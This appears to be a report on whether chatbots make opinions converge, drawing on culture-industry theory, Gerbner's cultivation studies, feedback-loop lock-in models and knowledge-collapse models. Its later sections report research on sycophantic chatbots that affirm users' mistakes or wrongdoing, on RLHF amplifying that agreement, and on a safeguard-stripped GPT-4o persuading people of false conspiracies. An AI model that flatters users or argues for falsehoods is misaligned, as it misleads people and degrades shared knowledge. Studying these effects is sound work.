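The history of American popular music allows a test of two of Adorno and Horkheimer's claims, that dominant companies make standard products and that customers come to want them. *Cycles in Symbol Production* (Peterson and Berger, 1975) compared the structure of the record industry with the music it produced from 1948 to 1973. Songs were more alike when a few companies dominated the market. A long period of growing concentration gave way to a short burst of competition and variety, and the market changed before the music did.

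*Lecture 3*, a set of university notes on the cultural industries, gives their main figures. Between 1948 and 1955, four companies (RCA, Decca, Columbia and Capitol) controlled 75% of the record market, and eight companies produced almost every hit. Rival companies often sold versions of the same song at the same time. Then television took much of radio's general audience, and stations turned to records aimed at particular groups of listeners. Between 1956 and 1959, the number of companies with hits tripled, the top four's hits fell from 74 to 34, and the duplicate versions disappeared. By the early 1960s, the top four had about a quarter of the market.

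Up to that point the study supports Adorno on supply, since concentrated ownership coincided with standardized songs. But it counts against him on demand, because the rush to rock and roll suggests that years of similar records had not made listeners want more of the same. Peterson and Berger thought the uniform songs of the early 1950s had left many of them unsatisfied. This evidence is indirect, because the buyers of 1956 included teenagers who had been small children in 1948, and the new companies promoted their records too.

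The link between concentration and sameness then weakened. Lopes (1992) studied 1969 to 1990, when the top four companies' share of hit singles rose from 46.5% to 81%. Under the earlier pattern, the music should have become more uniform, but new artists made up 49% of the singles chart by the end of the period, and rap, which first reached the charts in 1984, accounted for 28% of hit singles by 1990. Lopes explained this by an "open system" of production, in which a large company owns many competing labels and distributes the work of smaller firms. According to *Lecture 3*, a closed system, built to reduce risk, still makes standard products.

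Other researchers have narrowed the original finding further. Christianen (1995), in *Cycles in Symbol Production?*, noted that two analyses of 1980s data had rejected Peterson and Berger's hypotheses for that decade, and found no conclusive answer to whether Peterson and Berger's cycles exist. Gourvish and Tennent (2010), in *Peterson and Berger revisited*, found that the leading British companies also lost market share, but later than the American ones, and never recovered it because American companies entered the British market. Dowd (2004), in *Concentration and Diversity Revisited*, compared the cyclical account with the open-system account, in which concentration does less harm to diversity.

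These studies imply that the number of AI suppliers is a poor measure of how uniform their products are. Much depends on whether the products come from separate creators. A hundred writing apps that all run on one company's language model would resemble a hundred record labels that share a single songwriter. None of the studies measured whether people who bought similar records held similar opinions.

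### Gerbner's mainstream

George Gerbner, a communication researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, did compare audiences' opinions. His group, like Adorno, thought that television drama was an assembly-line product "governed by a relatively few formulas" and that the overall pattern mattered more than any one programme, but unlike him they measured both the programmes and the viewers.

From 1967 to 1979, Gerbner, Gross and colleagues analysed 1,674 programmes sampled from evening and weekend-daytime television drama (*Violence Profile No. 11*, 1980). Between 1969 and 1976, 64% of major characters were involved in violence, whereas official figures for 1970 showed about one violent crime for every 300 Americans. The researchers then wrote survey questions with a "television answer". One asked whether a person's chance of being involved in violence in a given week was nearer one in ten,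 as on television, or one in a hundred.

They asked four national samples of adults such questions between 1975 and 1979, and compared heavy viewers, who watched about four hours a day or more, with people who watched an hour or less. They argued that a true control group was impossible because almost everybody lived with television. They also thought that a laboratory experiment could not reproduce years of ordinary viewing, and that a lack of change might itself be an effect of television.

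Gerbner and colleagues at first expected heavy viewers of every kind to give more answers that matched the world as television shows it. Their 1980 report introduced a different prediction, "mainstreaming", in which viewing draws different groups towards a common outlook, whichever side they start from. Among people with low incomes, 84% of both light and heavy viewers overestimated their risk of violence. Among those with higher incomes, 62% of light viewers did, and the share among heavy viewers was close to 84%. They admitted that a ceiling could explain this, since a group already at 84% has little room to rise. Their results on trust are harder to explain that way. Non-white respondents were more mistrustful than white respondents overall, but heavy viewing went with less mistrust among non-white people and more among white people.

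In a chapter for Bryant and Zillmann's *Media Effects* (2002), Gerbner's group added figures from the General Social Survey, a large national survey of Americans. The first part of their table uses the 1980, 1983 and 1986 surveys, and the second uses those from 1994 to 1998.

| Share of respondents | Light viewers | Heavy viewers |
|---|---|---|
| Mistrustful of others, no college | 53% | 53% |
| Mistrustful of others, some college | 28% | 43% |
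| *Gap by education* | *25 points* | *10 points* |
| Call themselves conservative, Republicans | 70% | 50% |
| Call themselves conservative, Democrats | 18% | 24% |
| *Gap by party* | *52 points* | *26 points* |

Heavy viewers were also more likely to call themselves moderate, but their views were not necessarily centrist. On issues such as abortion and racial segregation, heavy-viewing liberals and conservatives held more similar views than light-viewing ones did, and the position they converged toward leaned to the right. On economic questions, heavy viewers tended to want both more social services and lower taxes.

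Conlon and Schwardmann measured the same kind of gap, and Gerbner's figures show that it can narrow while individuals disagree more. Television may have brought the average college-educated person closer to the average person without college, but among the college-educated, heavy viewers disagreed with one another more than light viewers did. Of the light viewers, 28% were mistrustful, so two of them picked at random would differ about 40% of the time. Of the heavy viewers, 43% were mistrustful, and two of them would differ about 49% of the time.

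### Hirsch's objection and Gerbner's reply

People choose how much television to watch, and those who watch four hours a day differ in other ways from those who watch one. If the shared-target rule described the effect of viewing, the education gap's narrowing from 25 points to 10 would mean that heavy viewing moved people 60% of the way to a common target. But it's at least as plausible that college-educated people who watch four hours a day already had more in common with people who never went to college, such as poor health or no job.

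Critics made similar points. Hughes found that the overall link between viewing and alienation seemed to disappear when he controlled for several characteristics at once. Doob and Macdonald (1979) found much the same for viewing and fear in Toronto after controlling for neighbourhood crime levels.

Paul Hirsch reanalyzed Gerbner's survey data in *The "Scary World" of the Nonviewer* (1980). Gerbner had grouped people who watched no television with light viewers, and people who watched eight or more hours a day with other heavy viewers. Hirsch separated them and found that non-viewers were more fearful and alienated than light viewers, while the most extreme viewers were less so than other heavy viewers. If television caused these attitudes, one would expect them to increase steadily with viewing.

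Gerbner's group replied that non-viewers and extreme viewers were few and unusual, and that controls applied to the whole population could hide opposite trends within it. The second point is sound, because if mistrust rises with viewing in one group and falls in another, the average may show no effect even though the groups are converging. The evidence from Gerbner's group included a 1977 survey in which viewing and alienation were unrelated among people who had not finished high school, but correlated at 0.14 among those with some college. That correlation remained after controls for eight characteristics, including income, age and race but not health or employment. It is small, accounting for about 2% of the variation in people's answers.

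Hirsch (1981) continued the dispute in *Distinguishing Good Speculation from Bad Theory*, objecting that Gerbner's revised theory could be made to fit almost any result. The 1980 report shows why. It paired mainstreaming with "resonance", the idea that television affects people most when it matches their own experience. Gerbner and colleagues found no link between viewing and fear among people with low incomes, and explained that these people were already in the mainstream. When the Toronto study found the strongest link among people in high-crime areas, they explained that those viewers had received a double dose, from television and from their own lives. Either explanation may be right, but if researchers can choose between them after seeing the data, no result can count against the theory.

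The New Jersey part of the 1980 report offered better evidence about cause because it followed the same 349 schoolchildren from one year to the next. Those who watched a lot of television became markedly more apprehensive. This supports the idea that television made them more fearful, but it doesn't show that different groups of children became more alike.

Comparisons between countries gave some support to the idea that uniform content matters. Gerbner's group studied American and Soviet television in 1989 and 1990 and found much stronger signs of mainstreaming in the United States, where the drama was less varied. In Britain, where American programmes filled only about 15% of screen time and British ones contained little violence, Wober found little evidence that television shaped people's images of violence. The countries differed in many other ways, so these comparisons are only suggestive.

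Across hundreds of studies, the average correlation between how much television people watched and how closely their answers matched the world shown on television was about 0.10. Gerbner's group argued that small differences can decide close elections. To the claim that active audiences make their own meanings, they replied that polysemy, the capacity of a text to carry several meanings, "is not limitless". People may disagree about every episode and still learn from thousands of them that strangers are dangerous. But the case for mainstreaming still depends on surveys in which people chose how much television to watch.

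### Chatbot users as an audience

The same flaw would affect a survey showing that Democrats and Republicans who use chatbots every day agree with each other more than those who don't, since people who take up chatbots may have been closer in outlook beforehand. Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment avoided this problem, but each conversation was brief, so it doesn't show what years of such conversations do, which is what Gerbner would have asked.

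The audience view makes testable predictions. On subjects where people have friends with settled views, or belong to a union or church that takes a position, users of the same chatbot should differ from one another about as much as similar non-users do. On obscure subjects that nobody around them discusses, they should differ less than non-users. They should also learn facts from the chatbot more readily than they change their commitments, as the soldiers did. A resident might accept a chatbot's case for flood protection and still oppose a dam beside her house, so a study would have to ask about both. Someone who consults a chatbot to win an argument should change their views less than someone who is trying to make up their mind. If people's views converged equally regardless of their friends and purposes, that would be strong evidence against the audience view.

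Lowery and De Fleur, in *Milestones in Mass Communication Research*, warn that changes in the variety of media content can make the axioms of one era useless in another. Lazarsfeld's findings about conversation date from a time when people could not converse with the media. *The People's Choice* explained the power of personal contact partly by its flexibility, since a friend who meets resistance can change the argument, and partly by the trust people place in someone they know. A chatbot can also adapt its argument, and some users trust it. Opinion leaders may also have asked the same chatbot, in which case their advice is no longer an independent check on its answers.

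The freedom to ignore what the media offered also protected audiences. *The necessary evolution of mass communication research in a fragmenting media landscape* (Boukes et al., 2026) points out that "mass" can describe the media that send a message or the audience that receives it, and that the internet has given people almost unlimited choice of media. A chatbot may be a mass medium in the first sense, with an audience of one in each conversation. Users choose the question, but like Herzog's listeners who hoped for advice, they are looking for an answer to absorb.

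In describing the three responses, Hall also assumes that the message belongs to someone else. If a resident gives a chatbot a few notes about the dam and asks it for a letter to the council, any argument the chatbot adds will go out under the resident's name. To negotiate with or oppose that argument, the resident has to notice it and remove it from their own letter. Many people do edit these drafts, and researchers can use experiments with writing assistants to test whether those who leave the suggestions in come to believe them.

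## The view that convergence needs no culture industry

Audience researchers tried to explain why people who receive the same content keep different opinions. People who follow different media also sometimes come to agree, because they have learned the same facts. If chatbots mainly pass on facts, their users' opinions could converge without any industry standardising them, and the result might be welcome. A more worrying possibility is that one small piece of evidence reaches people repeatedly, partly through chatbots that learned it from them, and that they mistake each repetition for new evidence. The mathematics is the same in both cases, but people have good reason to agree only in the first.

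### Learning the same things

Suppose two residents disagree about what share of repairs like the one proposed for their dam last 20 years. One thinks about one in five, and the other about four in five. Statisticians often describe a belief about an unknown proportion with a Beta distribution, which is set by two numbers, a and b. Roughly, someone with a Beta(a, b) belief thinks as if they had seen a successes and b failures, and their best estimate is a / (a + b). The pessimist's belief is Beta(2, 8), which gives 0.20, and the optimist's is Beta(8, 2), which gives 0.80.

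An engineer now shows them the records of 100 such repairs, of which 60 lasted. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, each resident adds 60 to a and 40 to b. The pessimist moves to Beta(62, 48) and the optimist to Beta(68, 42), so their estimates become 62/110, or 0.56, and 68/110, or 0.62. The two estimates are now close, although neither resident deferred to the other.

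The shared-target rule describes this change exactly. Each resident started with the equivalent of 10 trials and then saw n real ones, so:

new estimate = 10/(10 + n) × old estimate + n/(10 + n) × observed rate

The target is the observed rate of 0.60, and w is 100/110, or 0.91. The gap between the residents therefore shrinks to an eleventh of its original size.

The mathematicians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a much more general result in *Merging of Opinions with Increasing Information* (1962). Their theorem, which QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions* explains, concerns two people who start with different beliefs and watch the same events indefinitely. If the optimist gives some probability to everything that the pessimist thinks could happen, the pessimist can be certain that their forecasts will merge, meaning that the largest difference between the probabilities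 they give to any future event will shrink towards zero. If the reverse also holds, both can be certain. Parmigiani (2012), in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*, describes the people covered by the theorem as rational and "not too opinionated".

A resident who is certain that no repair ever lasts is too opinionated for the theorem, because they gave the first success zero probability. A stubborn resident who isn't certain will eventually come round, but the theorem sets no limit on how long that takes. For example, a resident with a Beta(200, 800) belief also starts at 0.20, but the 100 records move them only to 0.24, and they would need 7,000 records to get within 0.05 of the observed rate.

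The theorem also covers only forecasts of what both people will observe. Two residents who read the same engineers' reports for years may learn to predict the next report equally well, but they need not agree about the dams if one of them believes that the engineers lie. Even if they agreed fully about the dams, they could still disagree about whether to spend money on them or on a school. Shared evidence should therefore produce more agreement about facts than about values.

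### Chatbots as a source of facts

On this account a chatbot resembles the engineer with the records, and there is good evidence that people learn facts from chatbots. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, surveyed British adults after the 2024 general election and estimated that 13% of eligible voters had used chatbots in the week before it to find information relevant to their vote. In a separate trial, 1,147 people used either a chatbot or a search engine to research claims about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19. Research increased their belief in true statements relative to false ones by an estimated 0.26. Using a chatbot instead of a search engine made a further difference of only 0.02, indistinguishable from zero. In a follow-up with 1,711 people, instructing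 the chatbot to persuade or to be sycophantic made no detectable difference.

Comparing chatbots with search engines helps separate homogenisation from mere convergence. People who search choose among many pages, while people who ask a chatbot read one supplier's answers. If both groups' beliefs move equally, the uniform supply has had little extra effect. However, the trial compared average changes rather than the spread of opinion, and each session was short, so it does not show whether chatbot users became more alike than searchers did.

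American studies have found similar results. In *AI chatbots and political learning*, Taylor and Richey found that people who used ChatGPT to learn about crime rates or vaccine safety learned more than people without help, and about as much as people who used Google. Ash, Galletta and Opocher gave some California voters a chatbot that drew on the official guide to the November 2024 ballot measures, and others an ordinary digital version of the guide. The chatbot users answered in-depth questions better and were less overconfident.

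Facts can move even beliefs that people hold strongly. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) asked American adults to name a conspiracy theory they believed and had a chatbot argue against it. Average confidence fell from 80.5 to 69.6 on a scale of 100. In other groups, they removed possible causes of the effect one at a time: they told participants that the AI would try to change their minds, presented the conversation as a debate, halved the length of the replies, or told the chatbot to inform rather than persuade. None of these changes detectably weakened the effect, though the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about six points or more. When they told the chatbot to persuade without evidence or reasoning, confidence fell by only 3.8 points.

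In their second experiment, Costello and colleagues also asked whether participants' friends and family shared the belief. On the audience view, such agreement should make the belief harder to change. Among the quarter of participants whose friends and family agreed most, the conversation still reduced confidence by 7.3 points compared with a chat on an unrelated topic. This was less than the 13-point reduction for participants overall, but the researchers found no clear relationship between support from friends and resistance to the chatbot.

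The same project shows that accurate information does not always make opinions more alike. In the main group of the first experiment, participants' average confidence in their theory fell, but the standard deviation rose from 15.6 to 24.6. The researchers had admitted only people whose confidence was at least 50, so ratings had more room to fall than to rise, and some participants gave up their theory while others barely moved. The conversations probably brought believers closer, on average, to the sceptics around them, but they also made believers differ more in how firmly they believed.

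People also respond to false claims that look like evidence. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, recruited people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and had a version of GPT-4o, with its safeguards removed, argue for or against it. Belief rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it, although 91% of the theories were false. The ordinary version of the model had similar effects. When the researchers instructed it to use only accurate arguments, arguing for the theories raised belief by just 4.6 points, while arguing against them still lowered it by 11.

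An engineer who invented the 100 records would therefore bring the two residents' views together as reliably as an honest one. People can revise such beliefs, but only if someone corrects the false claims. After a second conversation corrected them, belief among participants whom the chatbot had misled fell below its starting point. The optimistic account of convergence depends on chatbots being accurate, and readers' judgement is only a partial safeguard.

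### Counting the same evidence twice

Genuine evidence can also mislead if people count it more than once. Suppose the engineer has records of only 10 repairs, six of which lasted. The residents see the figures in ten places, including a newspaper, a leaflet, a neighbour's email and a chatbot's reply, and assume each report describes a different set of repairs. They update their beliefs as if 60 repairs had lasted and 40 had failed, just as before.

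| Evidence | Pessimist's estimate | Optimist's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 100 separate repairs | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| 10 repairs, counted once | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| 10 repairs, counted ten times | 0.56 | 0.62 |

The repeated figures produce the same agreement as 100 separate repairs, but the evidence justifies closing only half of the original gap. The residents also become too confident. If the true rate were 0.40, six or more successes in 10 repairs would occur about one time in six, so that rate remains possible. Sixty or more successes in 100 separate repairs would occur less than once in 10,000 times. Residents who mistake the 10 repairs for 100 will dismiss a view that may well be right.

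This error is easy to make because a source rarely shows where its figures came from. Someone who asks three chatbots may think they have checked an answer twice, but if the chatbots learned from the same texts and reply similarly, the second and third replies add little evidence. The problem is worse when a chatbot has learned from the people who consult it, because it can repeat their own opinion to them as if it were independent support.

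Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, tested one turn of this cycle. They briefly showed 50 people groups of 12 faces and asked whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the groups were more sad, but people chose "more sad" 53% of the time. An image-recognition system trained on their answers chose it 65% of the time. New participants then gave their own answer to each group, saw the system's answer and could change theirs. Before using the system, they chose "more sad" 49.9% of the time. While using it, they chose "more sad" in 56.3% of their first answers on average, and in 61% in the final block. When people replaced the system, the bias did not grow.

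The system exaggerated the bias because people's answers were inconsistent, and the more common answer was the safer guess. When trained on random labels, 53% of them "more sad", it learned to call every group sad. This goes beyond double counting because the system inflated the majority's answer as well as repeating it. Glickman and Sharot also found that an accurate system improved people's judgement. Their participants had half a second to look at faces and no arguments to examine, so the effect may be weaker for political questions, which people can think over.

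### When false beliefs lock in

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models what happens if the cycle continues. One AI and N − 1 users all try to estimate the same unknown quantity. At every step, each receives a new, noisy reading of it and combines its private readings with what it hears from others. The users hear only from the AI, which hears from all of them.

A trust matrix records how much weight each gives to another's stated confidence. A value of 1 means taking it at face value, 0.1 means counting it at a tenth, and 0 means ignoring it. With three users, the matrix looks like this, where each row shows whom that participant trusts:

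| | AI | User 1 | User 2 | User 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AI** | 0 | λ1 | λ1 | λ1 |
| **User 1** | λ2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **User 2** | λ2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **User 3** | λ2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Here λ1 is the weight that the AI gives to each user as it learns from them, and λ2 is the weight that each user gives to the AI. Let p be the confidence that comes from a participant's private readings, which grows by the same amount with each reading. Then:

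AI's next confidence = p + (N − 1) × λ1 × a user's confidence

user's next confidence = p + λ2 × AI's confidence

Substituting the second line into the first shows the effect of one round trip from the AI to its users and back. The AI's old confidence returns multiplied by (N − 1)λ1λ2, plus whatever the private readings add.

If that product is below 1, the returning confidence fades with every trip, so new readings keep their influence and everyone converges on the truth. If it is above 1, the old confidence grows exponentially while the private readings add to it only at a steady rate. The earliest readings, with their errors, eventually outweigh all later ones, and everyone converges on a false value. This happens because users double-count their own views, treating the AI as an independent source when it has already absorbed those views.

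The matrix's largest eigenvalue gives the same threshold. It is the factor by which each step multiplies confidence after many exchanges. Suppose the AI's confidence is x, each user's is y, and one step multiplies both by η. Then (N − 1)λ1y = ηx and λ2x = ηy. Substituting for y gives η² = (N − 1)λ1λ2, so η exceeds 1 exactly when (N − 1)λ1λ2 does.

With N = 101, there are 100 users and lock-in requires 100λ1λ2 > 1. If trust is equal in both directions, it only has to exceed 0.1. With trust of 0.08, the product is 0.64, and after ten round trips about 1% of the original confidence remains. With trust of 0.12, the product is 1.44, and ten round trips multiply the original confidence by 38. In simulations by Qiu and colleagues, groups with a product of 0.9 converged towards the truth, while all 15 groups with a product of 1.1 settled on false values. People converged in both cases, so convergence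 alone would not show whether the product was above or below 1.

The result is less alarming if trust falls as the group grows. With fixed trust, the 1.2 billion weekly users that OpenAI reports for ChatGPT would lock in a false belief even if trust in each direction were only about 0.00003, which is hardly believable. Qiu and colleagues concede in a footnote that a poll of five million people may influence someone less than a private talk with five friends. If the AI averages its users' confidence instead of adding it up, λ1 is 1/(N − 1) and the product is just λ2, which stays below 1 as long as people trust the AI less than themselves, no matter how many users there are. The result therefore depends heavily on how strongly real chatbots learn from each additional user, which the paper doesn't estimate.

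Users in the model also never work out that the AI has learned from them. Qiu and colleagues extend the result to trust that differs between users and changes slowly, but only if the combined product stays above 1. A resident might stop believing a chatbot after several repairs it praised have failed, and if enough people did so, the product would fall below 1. In the theorem, "false" means anything other than exactly right. If many people's early readings are independent and unbiased, their errors will partly cancel, and the group may lock in a value close to the truth.

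To see how lock-in might look in ordinary language, Qiu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 Nano, a small language model, play 100 people with opinions on topics from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. The model also played an authority, which saw the group's opinions and advised each member. On all four topics, opinions clustered near one end or the other of a scale from 0 to 1. The instructions may have contributed to this result, since they described the authority as an expert, asked it to choose from the opinions already in the group, and told members to take an unambiguous stance. The members were also copies of one language model, which may defer to an authority more readily than people do.

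### The search for lock-in in real conversations

Qiu and colleagues then looked for a loss of variety in WildChat, a dataset of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI's models through a mirror site over about a year. They excluded conversations that looked automated and used language models to extract about 5.4 million concepts, such as "climate change", from the rest. A clustering program arranged the concepts in a tree, with similar ones on the same branch. The main analysis covered the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

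Their measure takes pairs of concepts at random and finds the smallest branch that contains both. If T is the number of concepts in the whole tree and B the number in that branch, then:

diversity = 1 − log(average of T/B) / log T

In a tree of a million concepts, "levee" and "flood wall" might share a branch of 10. T/B would then be 100,000, and a set of conversations with such pairs would score 0.17. "Levee" and "divorce" might share only the whole tree, and pairs like that would score 1.

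Over the year, the diversity of the value-laden concepts fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5. The diversity of all concepts fell with both models. People may have moved some kinds of task from one model to the other, but Qiu and colleagues doubt that this explains the difference on moral and political subjects. If chatbots generally narrowed people's ideas, diversity on these subjects should have fallen with both models.

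The evidence is stronger around model updates. Qiu and colleagues fitted separate curves before and after each date the site switched to a new version, and tested whether the trend changed abruptly. Diversity turned downwards at all three switches they could test. Most other influences change smoothly, so an abrupt turn suggests the update mattered. Other measures of diversity mostly agreed, though one pointed upwards after the last GPT-3.5 update. But a new version differs from the old one in many ways besides having learned from more recent human data, and the researchers say they are not certain why the drops occurred.

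They also followed the heaviest 1% of users individually, allowing for language, date and other differences. Updates were associated with lower diversity in all six versions of this analysis, but the association was statistically significant in only two. On the main measure it fell just short of significance (p = 0.07).

The measure captures which subjects people discuss but not which side they take, so even a clear result on WildChat could not show whether users' opinions converged. If one user asks a chatbot to defend abortion rights and another asks it to attack them, they count as similar. Two users with identical politics count as different if one asks about abortion and the other about taxes. The measure comes closer to Adorno and Horkheimer's idea that audiences share a way of sorting the world, because it shows whether people raise the same subjects.

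### Models of knowledge collapse

Economists also worry that reliance on AI may make people's shared knowledge less accurate or stop them from adding to it. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models people who repeatedly average their own beliefs with those of their contacts. In the model, everyone in a connected society eventually agrees, with or without AI. Adding an AI that learns from everybody and gives everybody the same answer changes only what they agree on, and therefore how close they come to the truth.

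Suppose two-thirds of a town belong to a majority group, and two people in the same group are four times as likely to be in contact as two people in different groups. In the model without AI, the majority's starting beliefs carry 75% of the weight in the final consensus, more than its two-thirds share, because its members mostly hear one another. If both groups rely on the AI equally and more than 80% of its training weight falls on the majority, the AI makes this distortion worse however segregated the town is. Giving the minority extra training weight can help when segregation is moderate but can overshoot when segregation is low.

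The speed of retraining also matters, because an AI that retrains quickly learns beliefs that it has just influenced. Acemoglu and colleagues show that when retraining is faster than a certain threshold, no range of training weights reliably improves accuracy across different networks and patterns of use. When it is slower, some weights do. Specialised systems that learn about each topic from the people who know it always make people more accurate than having no AI, and replacing them with one general system makes people less accurate on at least one topic. This supports Adorno and Horkheimer's worry about concentrated supply, though on grounds of accuracy rather than ownership.

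In this model everyone ends up agreeing completely, partly because people get no new evidence after the start and have no preferences of their own to keep them apart. Thejaswi and colleagues showed that when people keep such preferences about writing style, their differences in style shrink but don't disappear. The model is therefore more useful for predicting whose views will gain influence than for predicting how much disagreement will remain.

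*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) argues that good advice from AI can erode a community's general knowledge. Someone who studies how to invest learns both what they need and how markets work. What they learn about markets also benefits others, but people don't take that into account when deciding how hard to study. An AI that recommends a suitable portfolio gives them less reason to study. Each person may decide better today, but the community stops renewing its general knowledge. If effort falls sharply in response and the advice is accurate enough, that knowledge eventually vanishes. A more accurate AI can therefore do more harm, and Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar consider making its advice deliberately less precise.

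*Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) emphasises that collapse happens in the model only if people greatly reduce their effort once AI meets their immediate needs. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model uses identical generations that do not overlap, and argues that a more realistic population would change the results on stability. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar also find that some general knowledge survives if AI systems can generate some new knowledge without human effort.

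AI systems can also degrade when they learn from their own output, a problem known as model collapse. According to *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (2026), the harm to society depends on the severity of the collapse and the strength of people's incentive to do the task without AI. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, retrained small language models on model-written text ten times. A single model did best for the first few rounds, but a group of four models, each trained on a different part of the data, did best over all ten. Hodel and West measured how well the models predicted text from Wikipedia, so their result concerns the quality of the content supplied, not readers' opinions.

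### Overlap with the culture-industry thesis

These accounts share some of the five predictions drawn from Adorno and Horkheimer, but for different reasons.

| Prediction | Shared evidence | Double counting | Less effort to learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| People converge on what a common supplier provides | Only as far as varied sources with the same evidence would bring them | Yes | Not necessarily |
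| They do so whether or not it is true | No, if the supplier is accurate | Yes, above the threshold | No |
| Surface variety hides sameness | No | Partly, because many sources can hide one origin | No |
| The shared view affirms the existing order | No | Partly, because it favours what users already believed | No |
| The capacity to imagine alternatives weakens | No | Perhaps, if people stop meeting other views | Yes |

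Double counting comes closest to the thesis on the first two predictions. Convergence above the threshold is homogenisation by this report's definition, because in the model each user would have reached the truth from private readings alone, but the shared AI leads them all to the same error. Yet nobody has to own a studio, standardise a product or want a compliant audience for this to happen. Users of two rival chatbots could also lock in different beliefs because the chatbots learned from different early users. Someone comparing the two groups could wrongly attribute the difference to the companies.

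A culture industry should favour present arrangements even among people who dislike them, whereas a feedback loop would amplify radical opinions if most of its users began as radicals. The thesis and Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar predict similar effects on people's capacity to imagine alternatives, but from different causes. Adorno's audiences stop thinking because work has tired them and entertainment requires no effort, while the people in the economists' model stop learning because the advice they get is good. Finding that long-term chatbot users think of fewer solutions to a problem would therefore support both accounts, unless researchers also knew why the users had stopped trying.

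## The view that AI drives opinions apart

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, describe a case in which a chatbot gives people different answers. Someone who asks it whether films are getting longer is likely to get an affirming reply, and so is someone who asks whether they are getting shorter. Each leaves with more support for the opinion they brought. The accounts based on shared evidence and feedback assume instead that a chatbot gives everybody much the same answer.

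Some researchers think the same could happen in politics. A television network had to make programmes that millions of people would tolerate, but a chatbot can please each user separately. If people prefer a chatbot that agrees with them, mistake its agreement for fairness and consult it with nobody present to object, their opinions could become firmer and move further apart.

Chatbots tend to agree with their users. In *Large Language Models are Echo Chambers*, Nehring, Gabryszak and colleagues (2024) gave five systems 333 opinions adapted from tweets about climate change, abortion, feminism and atheism. On average, the systems agreed about three times as often as they disagreed. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 newer models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than other people did, even when the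 users described deceiving someone or breaking the law.

### Training on approval

Once a language model has learned to predict text, companies usually train it on human approval, a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of replies to the same prompt and choose the better one. A reward model learns from these choices to score any reply, and the language model learns to write replies that score highly. If raters favour replies that agree with the user, the reward model learns to score agreement higher.

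Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this makes a model more sycophantic. In their idealised account, training multiplies the probability of each reply by e^(β × reward) and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Here β measures how hard the training pushes towards high scores. In the simplest case, a reply either agrees with the user's mistake or corrects it, and each kind has a single score. Then:

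new odds of agreeing = old odds of agreeing × (odds that a rater prefers agreement)^β

Suppose a model initially agrees with a mistake 30% of the time, and raters prefer the agreeing reply 60% of the time (odds of 1.5). Training raises agreement to 39% when β, the strength of optimization toward raters' preferences, is 1, and to 76% when β is 5. A mild preference among raters can therefore lead the model to agree with the mistake most of the time. If raters instead preferred the correction 60% of the time, training with β = 5 would cut agreement to 5%.

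To test whether real reward models favour agreement or correction, Shapira and colleagues used factual questions in which the user backs a wrong answer, and scored 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring of several replies made the system more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the others, so training on approval doesn't always favour flattery.

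Raters may prefer agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sharing the mistake matters most when the same person writes the prompt and rates the replies.

Other evidence suggests that raters' preference for agreement is weak. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three collections of human ratings. Raters preferred the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in one collection, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third. The gap was often largest when the user was right, but there were exceptions that depended on who was rating. For moral and interpersonal claims that were wrong, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, a site where the public votes on replies, but slightly negative in a collection from annotators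 in five countries.

Developers can also use a language model to rate replies, and the written criteria it uses may accidentally reward agreement. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a model write criteria for "social harmony", the criteria rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They trained a small model on criteria that emphasised each of 20 such values, and on criteria that suppressed them. The model agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time when the values were emphasised and 36.9% when they were suppressed. The researchers chose these values because they were likely to favour sycophancy, so ordinary criteria could have a smaller effect.

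### A different target for each user

The shared-target rule assumed that a chatbot pulls everybody towards the same score. If each person instead has their own target, the spread depends on how the targets relate to people's existing opinions. Let x be a person's old opinion, m their target and w the weight they give it. Variance, written Var, is the square of the standard deviation. Covariance, written Cov, is positive when people with higher opinions also have higher targets. Then:

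new variance = (1 − w)² Var(x) + w² Var(m) + 2w(1 − w) Cov(x, m)

If everybody has the same target, the last two terms are zero and the rule is the same as before. Suppose instead the five residents who scored the dam 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8 have targets of 0, 2, 5, 8 and 10. The variance of their opinions is 4, the variance of the targets is 13.6 and the covariance is 7.2. With w = 0.25, the new variance is 2.25 + 0.85 + 2.7 = 5.8, so the standard deviation rises from 2 to about 2.4. The average stays at 5.

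Giving people different targets does not always push them apart, though:

| Targets for the five residents | New scores | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 7 for everyone | 3.25, 4.75, 5.5, 6.25, 7.75 | 1.5 |
| Halfway between each person's view and 5 | 2.4, 4.1, 5, 5.9, 7.6 | 1.75 |
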